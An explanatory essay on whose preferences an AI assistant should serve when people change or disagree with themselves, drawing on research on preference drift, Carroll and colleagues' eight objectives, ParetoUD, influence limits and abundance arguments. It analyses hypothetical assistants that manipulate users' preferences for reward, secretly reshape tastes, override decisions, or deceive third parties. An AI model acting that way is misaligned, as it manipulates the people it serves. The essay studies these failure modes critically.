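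The best-known difficult case for informed desire comes from John Rawls. A brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully aware of her options, wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her, and others think the case shows the theory is wrong. The theory fails more clearly for the indifferent Ana. The assistant took away her taste for music, and she might still not care about it even if we told her everything there is to know about it, including how much she used to love it.

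The third proposal counts a desire only if it formed in an acceptable way. This deals with Ana's indifference, and with Ben's new taste for loud music if the assistant produced it by stealth. But a good desire can form in an unacceptable way. Suppose a woman's parents bullied her into practising the piano as a child, and at 40 she plays every evening with great pleasure. If her desire to play doesn't count, selling her piano wouldn't harm her, which is absurd.

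"Acceptable" is also hard to define. If it means free from hidden manipulation, the village women's contentment counts as acceptable, because nobody manipulated them. We could require that desires form in decent conditions, with enough food, some education and a real choice of lives. That would exclude the women's contentment, but the theory would then depend on a list of things people need whether or not they want them, which a desire theory was supposed to avoid.

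Even with a good definition, the rule only identifies which desires to discard. If Ana's indifference doesn't count, we still have to decide whether to satisfy the tastes she had before, the ones she would have developed by now, or something else.

### Grief therapy and a drug for grief

Suppose a man's wife dies, and for months he wants little except to have her back. He could spend a year in therapy or take a drug that ends his grief tonight. Both would change his wants in the same way, so that he stops aching for her and wants to work and see his friends again. Hedonism favours the drug because it spares him a year of pain, but many people would still hesitate to take it.

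When therapy goes well, it works by engaging what the widower knows and cares about. He accepts that his wife is dead and finds a way of loving her that he can live with, and he can argue with the therapist or stop going. The drug would work whatever he thought of her, and it would remove remorse for a crime just as easily. He might also find that he remembers her without feeling anything, a loss he didn't agree to and may no longer be able to regret.

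Whether a treatment is good for him doesn't depend simply on whether it is a drug or talking, or on how fast it works. If a different drug only helped him sleep, so that he could face the loss during the day, few people would object. A therapist who spent a year convincing him, falsely, that his wife had never loved him might end his longing as surely as the first drug, but would leave him deceived about the most important relationship of his life. And if his grief had put his life in danger, and he understood what the first drug would do and asked for it, giving it to him might be the kindest choice, even though it works quickly.

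To help him, an assistant would therefore need to know what he would believe about his wife afterwards, whether he could refuse or turn back, and what else he would lose along with the grief. It could not learn any of this by comparing what he wanted before and after.

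## Whose preferences count when a person changes

A grieving widower wants his wife back. After a year of therapy, he may mostly want to work and see his friends. An assistant that helps him through that year has to decide which of these preferences to act on. It faces the same decision on a smaller scale whenever someone answers the same question differently at different times.

### Why one person gives different answers

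Suppose the assistant asks Ana on Monday whether she would like Loud or Low, and she says Loud. On Thursday she says Low. There are several possible explanations:

- Noise: she was tired on Thursday and tapped the wrong button.
- Framing: on Monday the assistant offered "full sound", and on Thursday it offered "sound that Ben can hear through the wall".
- Drift: her taste is slowly changing, as most people's does over the years, without her having decided anything.
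- A reasoned change of mind: on Wednesday a doctor told her that her hearing had got worse.
- Inner conflict: she wants loud music and also wants to be a considerate flatmate, and a different wish won each time.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on changes in people's preferences. In experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, although the two were equivalent. People's apparent preferences also depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. When a small reward and a larger, later one are both far off, many people plan to wait for the larger one, but they take the smaller one once it is within reach.

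Each explanation calls for a different response. If Ana's answers differ because of slips, the assistant should average them out. If she changed her answer because of what the doctor told her, it should act on that information. If only the wording changed, the assistant may have no way to tell which answer is the real one, and she may not have a settled preference at all. To respond well, the assistant has to know why her answer changed, and her two answers don't contain that information.

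### Asking the same question again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people change their answers to a serious moral question in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many years of life the transplant would add, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and participants took part in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts and patients in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

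On average, these people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less so when the facts were more evenly balanced.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the link with difficulty shows the changes were more than random noise. But the noisy-choice rule predicts the same link even for someone whose preferences never change, because under that rule people switch more often between options that are close in value.

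The comparison between sessions is better evidence of change. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how often the models agreed. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, which steady noise around a fixed preference wouldn't explain. The correlation was weak, at −0.12, but some people changed much more than others. In 153 participants, both the answers and the fitted models were less stable than the median, and the importance these people seemed to give each fact shifted a lot between sessions.

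Another 147 participants, who were stable on both measures, changed in a more orderly way, relying more and more on whichever fact mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they believed, which would be a reason to follow their later answers, or getting tired and taking a shortcut, which would favor their earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

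Models trained on these answers predicted the unstable group's choices less accurately than the stable group's. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices, its error rate on new pairs was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Some of this error is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that the person might reverse an hour later. But the networks also went out of date. For the unstable group, errors rose with the number of questions since training for three of the four training sessions, and the result for the fourth was borderline.

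The participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions, so doctors who allocate real kidneys might decide more consistently. Two weeks is also too short to show how people's values change as they grow older.

### One person without a conflict-free target

Even a designer who could remove all the noise would still face conflicts between a person's earlier and later preferences. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget what she said and order fast food. If both requests are sincere, the assistant can't fully satisfy both the earlier Alice and the later one.

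The definition of a conflict-free target covers this case if we replace people with versions of one person, and outcomes with policies. Let *EU*θ(π) be the total reward we expect from policy π when the person in cognitive state θ judges every step of it. A policy π is a conflict-free target when

*EU*θ(π) ≥ *EU*θ(π′) for every reachable state θ and every other policy π′

When no policy meets this condition, the situation has normative ambiguity, as it did for Bob and the conspiracy content.

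This kind of conflict is harder to settle than the one in the flat. Ana and Ben can bargain with each other, but two versions of Alice can't, because they never exist at the same time. The assistant also affects which versions of Alice will exist, whereas Ana and Ben both exist whatever it plays.

### Eight objectives and a reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose for a person whose preferences change. One of their test cases, adapted from Derek Parfit, is a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to start, but once he became a poet he would hate it.

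Carroll and colleagues put his dislike at −10 per step. The other details here are invented to make the comparison easy. Each year, the assistant either encourages Derek or leaves him alone:

| | Encourage | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Derek with his ambition | 10 | 0 |
| Derek as a poet | −10 | 0 |

Derek starts out wanting to be a poet, and the assistant plans ten years ahead. After a year of encouragement, he becomes a poet. After a year without it, he gives up writing and dreams of being a poet again.

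| Objective | How it judges a plan | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each year by Derek's preferences in that year | Encourage him every other year |
| Final reward | Every year by the preferences he ends up with | Encourage him for nine years, then stop |
| Initial reward | Every year by the preferences he started with | Encourage him every year |
| Natural-shift reward | Each year by the preferences he would probably have had without the assistant | Encourage him every year |
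| Constrained real-time reward | Like real-time reward, but the plan must not alter how his preferences develop | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The current year only, by his current preferences | Encourage him every other year |
| Privileged reward | Every year by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Derek must do at least as well as with no assistant, and no other such plan may be better for one Derek and worse for none | Leave him alone |

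Real-time reward creates an influence incentive here, as it did in the flat. The assistant earns 10 points by encouraging Derek, lets him quit when he hates writing, then encourages him again once his ambition returns. Doing this five times earns 50 points and leaves Derek with five abandoned careers. Myopic reward leads to the same cycle without any planning, because encouragement scores best whenever Derek has his ambition, just as clickbait scored best for the short-sighted recommender.

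The case for final reward is that people are often better judges of their lives in hindsight. But it lets the assistant choose which preferences a person has when they look back. Derek hates eight of his nine years of encouragement, and then the assistant stops so that his ambition returns by the end. With his ambition back, he approves of all nine years, for a score of 90. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings similar to this objective, because people rate an answer after reading it.

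Initial reward ignores any later change in Derek's preferences, but the best plan under it still causes one. His original self wants encouragement every year, so the plan scores 100 even though it turns him into someone who hates encouragement for nine years out of ten. In other cases, initial reward locks people into the preferences they started with. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the chatbot later might not help, because by then Charlie could have become more attached to them.

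Natural-shift reward is meant to avoid this by following the changes that would have happened anyway. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives take a similar approach. Without the assistant, Derek would have kept his ambition for all ten years, so natural-shift reward leads to the same miserable plan as initial reward. It also does not reward the assistant for helping people become better judges of their own lives than they would have become alone.

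Constrained real-time reward rules out any influence on a person's preferences. For Derek, this includes any change that would appear only after the tenth year. In most of the cases that Carroll and colleagues examine, the only policy it allows is to do nothing. A tutoring system built this way couldn't lead a pupil to love chemistry unless she would have come to love it on her own.

Privileged reward works well if the designer chooses the right preferences, but choosing them was the original problem. If the designer privileges Derek's ambition, the assistant makes him a poet who hates poetry, while privileging the poet's view means Derek never gets to try. Another candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

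### A rule that gives every self a veto

The last objective, ParetoUD, starts from what Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. A policy π passes this test when

*EU*θ(π) ≥ *EU*θ(π_noop) for every reachable state θ

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that is Pareto-efficient, with the versions of the person in place of different people. Each of the other seven objectives can select a policy that some version of the person considers worse than having no system at all. ParetoUD can't, because doing nothing always passes and is there to fall back on.

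The test can also rule out everything except doing nothing, because every version of Derek has a veto. Suppose *n* years of encouragement are worth 10*n* to the Derek with the ambition and −10*n* to the poet, while doing nothing is worth 0 to both. Then even one year of encouragement fails the test, and it would still fail if it were worth only −0.1 to the poet. If the assistant respects the poet's veto, the poet will never exist, and the Derek who does exist will spend ten years wishing he were a poet.

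A new option can avoid the veto. Suppose the assistant could find Derek a weekly writing class, which he would value at 4 a year while he has his ambition and at 1 a year as a poet. Offering the class every year passes the test whether or not it changes him, because every judge involved prefers it to doing nothing, as with the headphones in the flat.

Such options may be rare. Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend inaction in many real situations, and point out that inaction is a poor standard when someone's preferences are already developing under an addiction. Carroll and colleagues respond to the general worry by saying that if no action passes, a designer should ask whether to build the system at all. Their comparison assumes that the designer already knows every version of a person's reward function and how each one arises, so better data wouldn't resolve the disagreement between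 those versions.

### Asking people how they want to change

All eight objectives score a plan by how much people value what happens at each step. None of them directly represents a person's opinion about the change in their own preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that no method can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones without this information.

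One of them dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them, because the dislike rules out a lot of good food. A recommender that changed this taste would be helpful, while one that catered to it could keep the user stuck with it. People also care how a change comes about. Ben might be happy to acquire a taste for loud music by going to concerts with Ana, but object if the assistant secretly gave him the same taste.

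Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should predict how its choices would change a person and ask permission first. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's contents before they watch it. In the flat, the assistant could tell Ben that ten loud evenings would probably leave him enjoying loud music, and ask whether he wants that. A recommender could also show people what it has concluded about them, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let them correct it.

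To ask an honest question, though, the assistant must predict such effects well, and researchers have trouble measuring them even after they happen. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could change a person's meta-preferences first and then obtain genuine consent. They describe meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences, but say nobody knows how hard they would be to manipulate.

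Derek's case is difficult for a different reason, because he would consent now and regret it within a year. He could agree on the condition that he can stop at any time and that the assistant won't start again unless he asks. That would prevent the repeated cycle, but his present and later selves would still disagree about whether he should have started.

The European Union's AI Act sets a narrower limit. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

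### Limiting how far a system can move people

Kanwal and Tran propose limits that would apply even when a system has a person's approval. They compare how someone's preferences develop under the system's policy π with how they would develop under a baseline policy π₀. The gap at time *t* is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

where E means the average expected state and *d* is a measure of distance. One limit caps the gap at every moment, so that Δ(*t*) ≤ δ. Another caps the sum of the gaps over the whole period. The baseline doesn't have to be inaction. For a tutoring system, it could be the effect of a human tutor.

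In the flat, we can measure the gap by how far the assistant has raised Ben's value for Loud above 0. If δ is 2, Loud can reach a combined value of only 12, below Low's 13, so the assistant gains nothing by changing Ben's preferences. If δ is 4, Loud can reach 14. The assistant then has a reason to raise Ben's value to 4 and play Loud every night, even though he still likes it least of the three options. A limit that seems modest can therefore let a system change someone's preferences enough to benefit from it, and Kanwal and Tran leave the numbers for others to choose.

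Kanwal and Tran intend the formula's δ to limit the speed of change, but it limits only the size of the gap, which could open in a single evening. To limit speed, a designer would have to cap how much the gap grows from one evening to the next. The formula also compares averages, so it would not detect a policy that is equally likely to raise or lower Ana's value for Low by 3.

A more basic problem is that we can't judge whether a change was good by its size. An inspiring teacher might exceed a limit that a patient propagandist stays within. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other constraints. For example, a system shouldn't increase people's factual errors, and it should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. People should also endorse the path they have taken when they look back on it. This last constraint would be weak by itself because, as with final reward, the assistant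 could change people so that they approve. The limit on influence makes that harder. But the proposal is a theoretical sketch, and they haven't tested it on a working system.

### Assistants that hold people to their past

An assistant can also do harm by preventing change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 people who each had a personal assistant. Each person's values are a point in a space with 60 dimensions. The values that would best suit their circumstances are another point, which drifts over time and sometimes jumps. At each step, people move a little towards that second point, their friends' values and their assistant's picture of them, and also move slightly at random. The assistant's picture is a running average of the person's past values, so its influence always pulls the person back towards those values.

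For one person whose circumstances drift steadily, the researchers worked out how far behind she falls. Measured in steps of drift, her lag is

(α + λ) / (λ*w*)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of her, and *w* is how quickly she learns from her circumstances. In the simulation's standard settings, α and λ are 0.1 and *w* is 0.05, so she is 40 steps behind. With no pull from the assistant she would be 20 steps behind, and with a pull of 0.5 she would be 120 behind. If the assistant with the stronger pull also updated its picture five times as fast, the lag would return to 40.

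Sudden changes caused more trouble. After an extreme jump in circumstances, people with weak assistants recovered quickly, while people with strong ones stayed badly adapted and kept using them. In the model, people stop using an assistant when it no longer matches their values, but the strong assistants still matched because they held people to values that no longer suited them.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant should reduce its influence and learn faster when a person's values don't suit her circumstances. This worked in the simulation, where the researchers could look up the values that suited her. A real assistant would have to discover them, which is the main difficulty. The simulation also rewards people for fitting in, so by its measure a dissenter in an unjust society would be badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that resisting social change may sometimes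 be a moral duty and say that they aren't offering ethical advice.

Stronger assistants cause longer delays in the simulation because they are assumed to pull people only towards their past. The paper calls this pull "alignment strength", but a well-aligned assistant could just as well help someone think through a new situation. The simulation is therefore a warning about a particular design, and it doesn't measure how often real assistants work this way.

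Another of its results concerns two groups whose circumstances suit different values, +1 for one group and −1 for the other. When friends' influence is much stronger than learning from circumstances, both groups end up near 0. They no longer disagree, but neither has the values that suit it. The assistants don't affect this outcome, because in steady circumstances their pictures of people's values catch up with the actual values and stop pulling on them.

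### Weighing past, present and future selves

Tomašev and colleagues point out that an assistant learning only from someone's past gives no weight to the person she will become. They contrast this with the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), that a rational choice should follow a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves.

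Suppose Derek's ambition gets a weight of *w* and the poet's view gets the rest. A year of encouragement is then worth

10*w* − 10(1 − *w*) = 20*w* − 10

which is positive when *w* is more than 1/2. If the poet's dislike were only −1, encouragement would be worthwhile whenever *w* was more than 1/11. So this approach takes account of how strongly each self feels, and a mild future regret can't veto a great present ambition.

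The verdict depends on how much weight each self gets, and it is hard to say how much that should be. Most adults would give little weight to their wish at the age of eight to be an astronaut, but much more to a promise they made last month. We could weight each self by how long it exists. But then the poet would get nine-tenths of the weight if we encouraged Derek every year and none if we left him alone, so the weights would depend on the decision they are supposed to guide.

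The numbers also have to be on a common scale, which is as hard to justify for two versions of Derek as it was for Ana and Ben. Pettigrew's proposal is about how people should choose for themselves. A designer who turned it into an objective for an assistant would still need to limit how much the assistant could influence people. Otherwise, the assistant could score better by producing future selves who were easy to please.

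### When a person disagrees with herself

At eleven at night, Ana wants to hear one more record, go to sleep and be kind to Ben. Her preferences haven't changed since dinner, but they conflict. *The self-unalignment problem*, a forum essay, argues that alignment proposals usually neglect this kind of conflict. It models a person as a set of parts with different wants, a shared picture of the world, and some process that turns the parts' wants into action. "What Ana wants" could then mean either the result of that process or what the parts want.

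An assistant that pursues only the result a user asks for may sacrifice other things the user cares about. In one of the essay's examples, a user asks for help to be more productive at work. The assistant fulfills the request by changing the user to care less about friends, family, sports and art, because that might free up attention for work.

An assistant that serves the parts of a person may override the person's actual decision. For example, suppose a user asks for a nice holiday destination for a couple. The assistant simulates years of the user's inner dialogue, concludes that the user secretly wants to leave the relationship, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a fight.

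A designer could instead train a system to represent the whole person and then make every part of that representation more capable. According to the essay, some parts may be easier to represent or improve than others, so the outcome could depend more on the training than on what the person originally wanted.

Meta-preferences don't always settle the matter either, because the parts of a person can disagree about which of them should win. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes might quit and be glad of it, or he might decide that he enjoys smoking and stop feeling guilty. Either way, his preferences and meta-preferences would end up in harmony, so an assistant can't use harmony to decide which way to help him.

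A reader of the essay suggested that an AI should simply do what people say and avoid causing damage. The reply was that almost any action carries some risk of damage, so a strict reading could require the AI to do nothing. ParetoUD led to the same result for Derek's assistant.

The essay doesn't claim to have a solution, and its view that existing proposals fail is a judgement rather than an experimental result. Carroll and colleagues are more hopeful, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count. A friend staying with Ana might ask whether she has to work in the morning, remind her how she felt the last time she stayed up, then let her choose.

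## Whether enough resources can end conflict when wants have no limit

The headphones ended the conflict in the flat without changing what either flatmate wanted. Russell's tenfold growth in world output would apply the same remedy on a far larger scale. Whether it could work depends on how much people who already have plenty would value having more, because only some wants have a limit.

### Four shapes of wants

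Suppose two flatmates, Ana and Ben, have to divide a stock of some good, and each cares only about how much each of them gets. The table lists the four shapes their wants could have, where *x* is the number of units a person gets. In each case, both flatmates have wants of the same shape.

| Shape | Value of *x* units | Is there a conflict-free target? |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable | *x*, up to a maximum of 10 | Yes, once the stock reaches 20 |
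| Unbounded, with shrinking gains | ln(1 + *x*) | Never |
| Unbounded, with constant gains | *x* | Never |
| Positional | 1 for having more than the other person, otherwise 0 | Never |

A preference is satiable if some finite amount fully meets it. Ten units are enough for each flatmate, so a stock of 20 ends the conflict, and neither would mind if the other took anything left over.

Someone with an unbounded preference always wants more. If Ana and Ben both have such preferences, each one's favourite division is the one that gives them the whole stock. This is true whether the stock is one unit or 1,000, so no amount of growth produces a conflict-free target. It also holds whether Ana gains less from each extra unit or the same amount, because she ranks 900 units above 500 either way. The difference only affects how much she would risk to get the extra 400.

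Even one person with unbounded wants rules out a conflict-free target. If Ben is content with ten units but Ana always wants more, she would still want his ten.

A positional preference is a preference for having more, or ranking higher, than other people. If Ana and Ben each want to have more than the other, at most one of them can be satisfied, even if the total supply doubles. Both could be satisfied only if they competed over different things, for example if Ana wanted to be the better pianist and Ben the better cook.

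All this applies to goods that people have to divide. Any number of people can own a copy of the same recording, so Ana could want every album ever made without depriving Ben of anything.

### Drexler's argument that growth makes fighting pointless

Even if growth can't produce a conflict-free target, it might leave people with much less reason to fight. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued this in a 2018 talk in London, and the article *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* develops the idea. "Paretotopian", combining "Pareto" and "utopia", describes a future in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost nobody is worse off.

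Suppose two parties, such as countries, each hold 0.5 units of resources. If the total grows by half, to 1.5, and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with 0.15, less than a third of what it started with. If the total grows to 1,000 and one party takes 90%, the other still gets 100, which is 200 times what it started with. Drexler imagines a world in which billionaires build starships and the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft.

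To see whether fighting is worthwhile, suppose that a party can accept an even split of 500, or fight for 900 and fall back to 0.5 if it loses. If *u* is the value it puts on an amount, fighting is a mistake when the risk of defeat is greater than

[*u*(900) − *u*(500)] / [*u*(900) − *u*(0.5)]

The top of the fraction is what the party gains by winning instead of sharing, and the bottom is the whole distance between victory and defeat. With logarithmic utility, *u*(*x*) = ln *x*, the threshold is ln 1.8 / ln 1,800, or about 7.8%. With linear utility, *u*(*x*) = *x*, it is 400/899.5, or about 44%. The same calculation for other totals gives:

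| Total after growth | Threshold with logarithmic utility | Threshold with linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59% | 71% |
| 10 | 20% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 7.8% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.1% | 44% |

With logarithmic utility, taking 90% of the resources instead of half adds ln 1.8, or about 0.59, to a party's utility, whatever the total. Growth leaves this gain unchanged but keeps raising what the party would lose if defeated. With linear utility, the gain grows as fast as the possible loss, so the threshold levels off at four-ninths.

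In the logarithmic case, growth therefore makes conflict less likely but doesn't eliminate it. A party that was 95% sure of winning should still fight for 900. In the linear case, a party with a 60% chance of winning should fight no matter how large the total becomes.

The result also depends on what the loser gets. If a defeated party got 100 instead of 0.5, the thresholds would rise to about 27% and 50%. Abundance could therefore give a party more reason to gamble by making defeat bearable.

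*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges a weakness in the logarithmic model, which values doubling an income of $100,000 exactly as much as doubling one of $100 million. Most people would care far more about the first doubling. This difference helps the argument because it suggests that someone with $100,000 today would see little difference between the two enormous fortunes. But it also means that the parties have to decide while they are still poor. According to the article, the argument requires people who understand what is coming to make something close to a single decision about the whole expansion.

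A thousandfold expansion could instead arrive in small steps, since growth of 50% repeated 17 times multiplies the total by about 985. If the parties divided the gains after each step, and the loser of a fight fell back only to what it held before that step, the threshold with logarithmic utility would be 59% every time. The parties could therefore fight at each of the 17 steps, even though neither would have risked the whole expansion in a single decision.

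The article also acknowledges that the desire for power over other people would remain a problem, and that countries need to feel secure against richer neighbours. Drexler hopes that purely defensive systems could provide that security. In *Inequality in abundance* (2022), a legal scholar doubts that plenty would reach everyone, citing Amartya Sen's finding that famines have occurred in societies with enough food for all, and describing how the British in colonial Lagos hoarded land and water.

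### How much money people say they want

Economics textbooks often state that human wants are unlimited. *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2022) tested this on 7,860 people. Participants imagined their absolutely ideal life and chose one of eight hypothetical lotteries, with prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion. In 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough.

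*Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022), a summary for the British Psychological Society, reports that the share of people who wanted as much as they could get ranged from 8% in China to 39% in Indonesia, and was 32% in the United States. People who chose the top prize were more likely than others to say they would spend it on social problems, although most would have spent it on themselves. Someone who wants $100 billion to cure malaria may want something expensive but limited.

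The study is good evidence that unlimited wants are not universal. But a sizeable minority had them in every country, and one such person is enough to leave a designer with no conflict-free target. Limited wants can also be hard to meet. Giving $10 million to each of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, about six times Russell's estimate of the value of the extra income from general-purpose AI.

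The choices were also hypothetical. Someone who thinks $10 million would be plenty may think differently after ten years among people who have $50 million.

### Wanting more than other people have

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds. In the first, they had twice as much as other people. In the second, they had twice as much as in the first but less than everyone else. When the choice was about income, 48% chose the first world, where they had less money but more than other people, according to Harvard Magazine.

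Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put a similar question to 1,552 people in Germany. Participants chose between earning €3,000 a month while others earned €2,000 and earning €4,000 while others earned €6,000, with prices the same in both cases, or said they had no preference. About 33% gave the positional answer, choosing the lower income that put them ahead of others. Only 25% made the equivalent choice for leisure time and 16% for debt. For their own child's IQ, more people chose for the child to be ahead than chose the higher score. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to give the positional answer about income, which suggests that the question measures what it is meant to.

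The strength of these preferences matters as much as how common they are. Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, ran choice experiments with 4,934 Americans. On average, participants would give up 0.164% of their own income to lower the average income of their peers by 1%. On these figures, when everyone's income rises by 1%, the rise in other people's income cancels about a sixth of the benefit. So growth would still leave most people feeling better off, even though they can't all be richer than their peers.

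Participants would give up more, 0.259% of their income, to have others believe that they earned 1% more. Bottan and colleagues estimate that being richer than others matters at most a fifth as much as looking richer. This makes positional wants easier to satisfy, though in a rather disturbing way. An assistant could please both flatmates by misleading Ana's friends into believing that she is richer than Ben, and Ben's friends into believing the opposite.

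People don't readily admit to such preferences. To get the estimates, the researchers paid participants to predict what most others would choose, and assumed that the predictions reflected each participant's own wishes. When the researchers asked directly, the average participant preferred to seem poorer. The averages also include some people who would have paid to make their peers richer.

Critics of this research point to people's actual choices. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that these show more interest in real income than in relative income. Friedman, in *Relative vs Absolute Wealth and Revealed Preference*, suggests looking at migration, since moving from a rich country to a poor one is an easy way to improve one's relative position. Far more people try to move the other way. But migrants may still compare themselves with the people they left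 behind, and many are also seeking safety. Bottan and colleagues cite a study that found people were more likely to move to areas with lower average incomes.

In *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026) analysed survey data from over 90,000 people in 109 countries. In 80% of the countries, wellbeing was more closely associated with people's income rank within their country than with their income. Economic growth can't raise everyone's rank. However, the association between rank and wellbeing was more than three times as strong in the most materialistic countries, and about 80% weaker in those with the highest civic engagement. These are correlations, but they suggest that how much people care about their rank may depend on the society they live in.

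### Income and happiness

If happiness stopped rising above a certain income, this would suggest that some of the benefits of money are satiable. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton made the best-known claim of this kind in 2010, and Kahneman later re-examined it with two other researchers to settle a dispute over conflicting results. *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* (Arslan, 2024) summarises their conclusion that happiness rises with the logarithm of income on average, but flattens above $100,000 a year among the unhappiest 20% of people. Arslan doubts the flattening because the researchers took the threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it from the new data.

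A logarithmic relationship means that every doubling of income goes with the same increase in happiness, so each extra dollar matters less than the last. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* found much the same curve for wellbeing using methods that didn't assume it. *Money and Happiness* (2024), a self-published study by Matthew Killingsworth, compared 33,269 Americans of varied incomes with two groups of wealthy people, one of 49 and one of 2,129. The wealthy were substantially happier, with no sign of a plateau. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Killingsworth thinks that if money stops making a difference, it probably does so at a much higher level than researchers had thought.

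These studies fit the assumption of shrinking gains better than satiation or constant gains. But they compare different people, and the wealthy may be happier for reasons other than their money. They also measure wellbeing, not preferences. A person can truthfully say that $10 million is all they want and still be happier with $20 million, or keep wanting more money after it has stopped making them happier.

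### When wants grow with what people have

So far each person's wants have kept the same shape while resources grew. Suppose instead that people always want 1.2 times what they consumed last year, and that supply grows by 10% a year. If they consumed 100 units last year, they want 120 this year and get 110. Next year they want 132 and get 121. The share of wants that stays unmet is

1 − 1.1/1.2 ≈ 8.3%

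every year. After ten years people consume about 259 units and want 283. They have far more than they used to want, but the unmet share is the same and the gap has grown from 10 units to almost 24.

Supply would have to grow by 20% a year to close the gap, and even that would work only if faster growth didn't raise people's expectations further. A system could also close the gap by persuading people to want only 1.1 times last year's consumption, which would take fewer resources but could amount to sedation.

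The economist Richard Easterlin claimed that real wants behave somewhat like this. *Economic development and emotional well-being* recounts his observation that life satisfaction in the United States showed no clear upward trend despite decades of economic growth, a pattern that researchers still dispute. Easterlin also studied surveys that asked Americans which of ten desirable goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that people wanted about two more of these goods than they had, even as their incomes rose.

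In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalysed the same surveys using all 11,865 participants. About a third had no unmet wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain alleges that the earlier work relied on selected parts of the data, and says that economics journals have resisted publishing the new analysis.

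The reanalysis makes it hard to maintain that everyone's wants rise in step with what they have. But the list included only ten goods, so someone who owned all ten couldn't report wanting an eleventh. Bain and Bongiorno tried to avoid this limit by looking at broader questions in the surveys, and found that only about half of people wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. That share grew between the 1970s and the 1990s, which shows that the desire for wealth isn't fixed.

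### When one person's wants dominate the sum

If resources can't satisfy everyone, the assistant needs a rule for dividing them. Choosing the division with the highest total value works badly when the value of an extra unit falls faster for some people than for others. Suppose the assistant has 1,000 units to divide between Ana, who values *x* units at 10 × ln(1 + *x*), and Ben, who values each unit at 1. Ana's first units are worth more to her than they would be to Ben, but her gain from an extra unit falls to 1 once she has nine. The total is therefore highest when Ana gets nine units and Ben gets 991, and Ana would still get only nine if there were a million units to divide.

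Robert Nozick took this to an extreme in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* by imagining a "utility monster" that gains far more from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. A rule that maximises total utility would sacrifice everyone else to the monster. Derek Parfit replied that we can't really imagine a life millions of times better than ours, so we shouldn't put much trust in our reaction to the example. But Ben could take nearly everything without such a life, as long as his gains didn't shrink.

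The assistant could rescale everyone's scores to run from 0 to 10, as it did with the music. With 1,000 units, the split with the highest rescaled total gives Ana about 144 units and Ben about 856, for scores of 7.2 and 8.6. Rescaling would also restrain the monster, which could never count for more than 10 points.

Rescaling ignores how much more one person would gain than another, so it disregards a person's enormous need as well as a monster's enormous gains. If Ana needs medicine for severe pain and Ben would mildly enjoy having it as a souvenir, rescaling treats the medicine as equally important to both.

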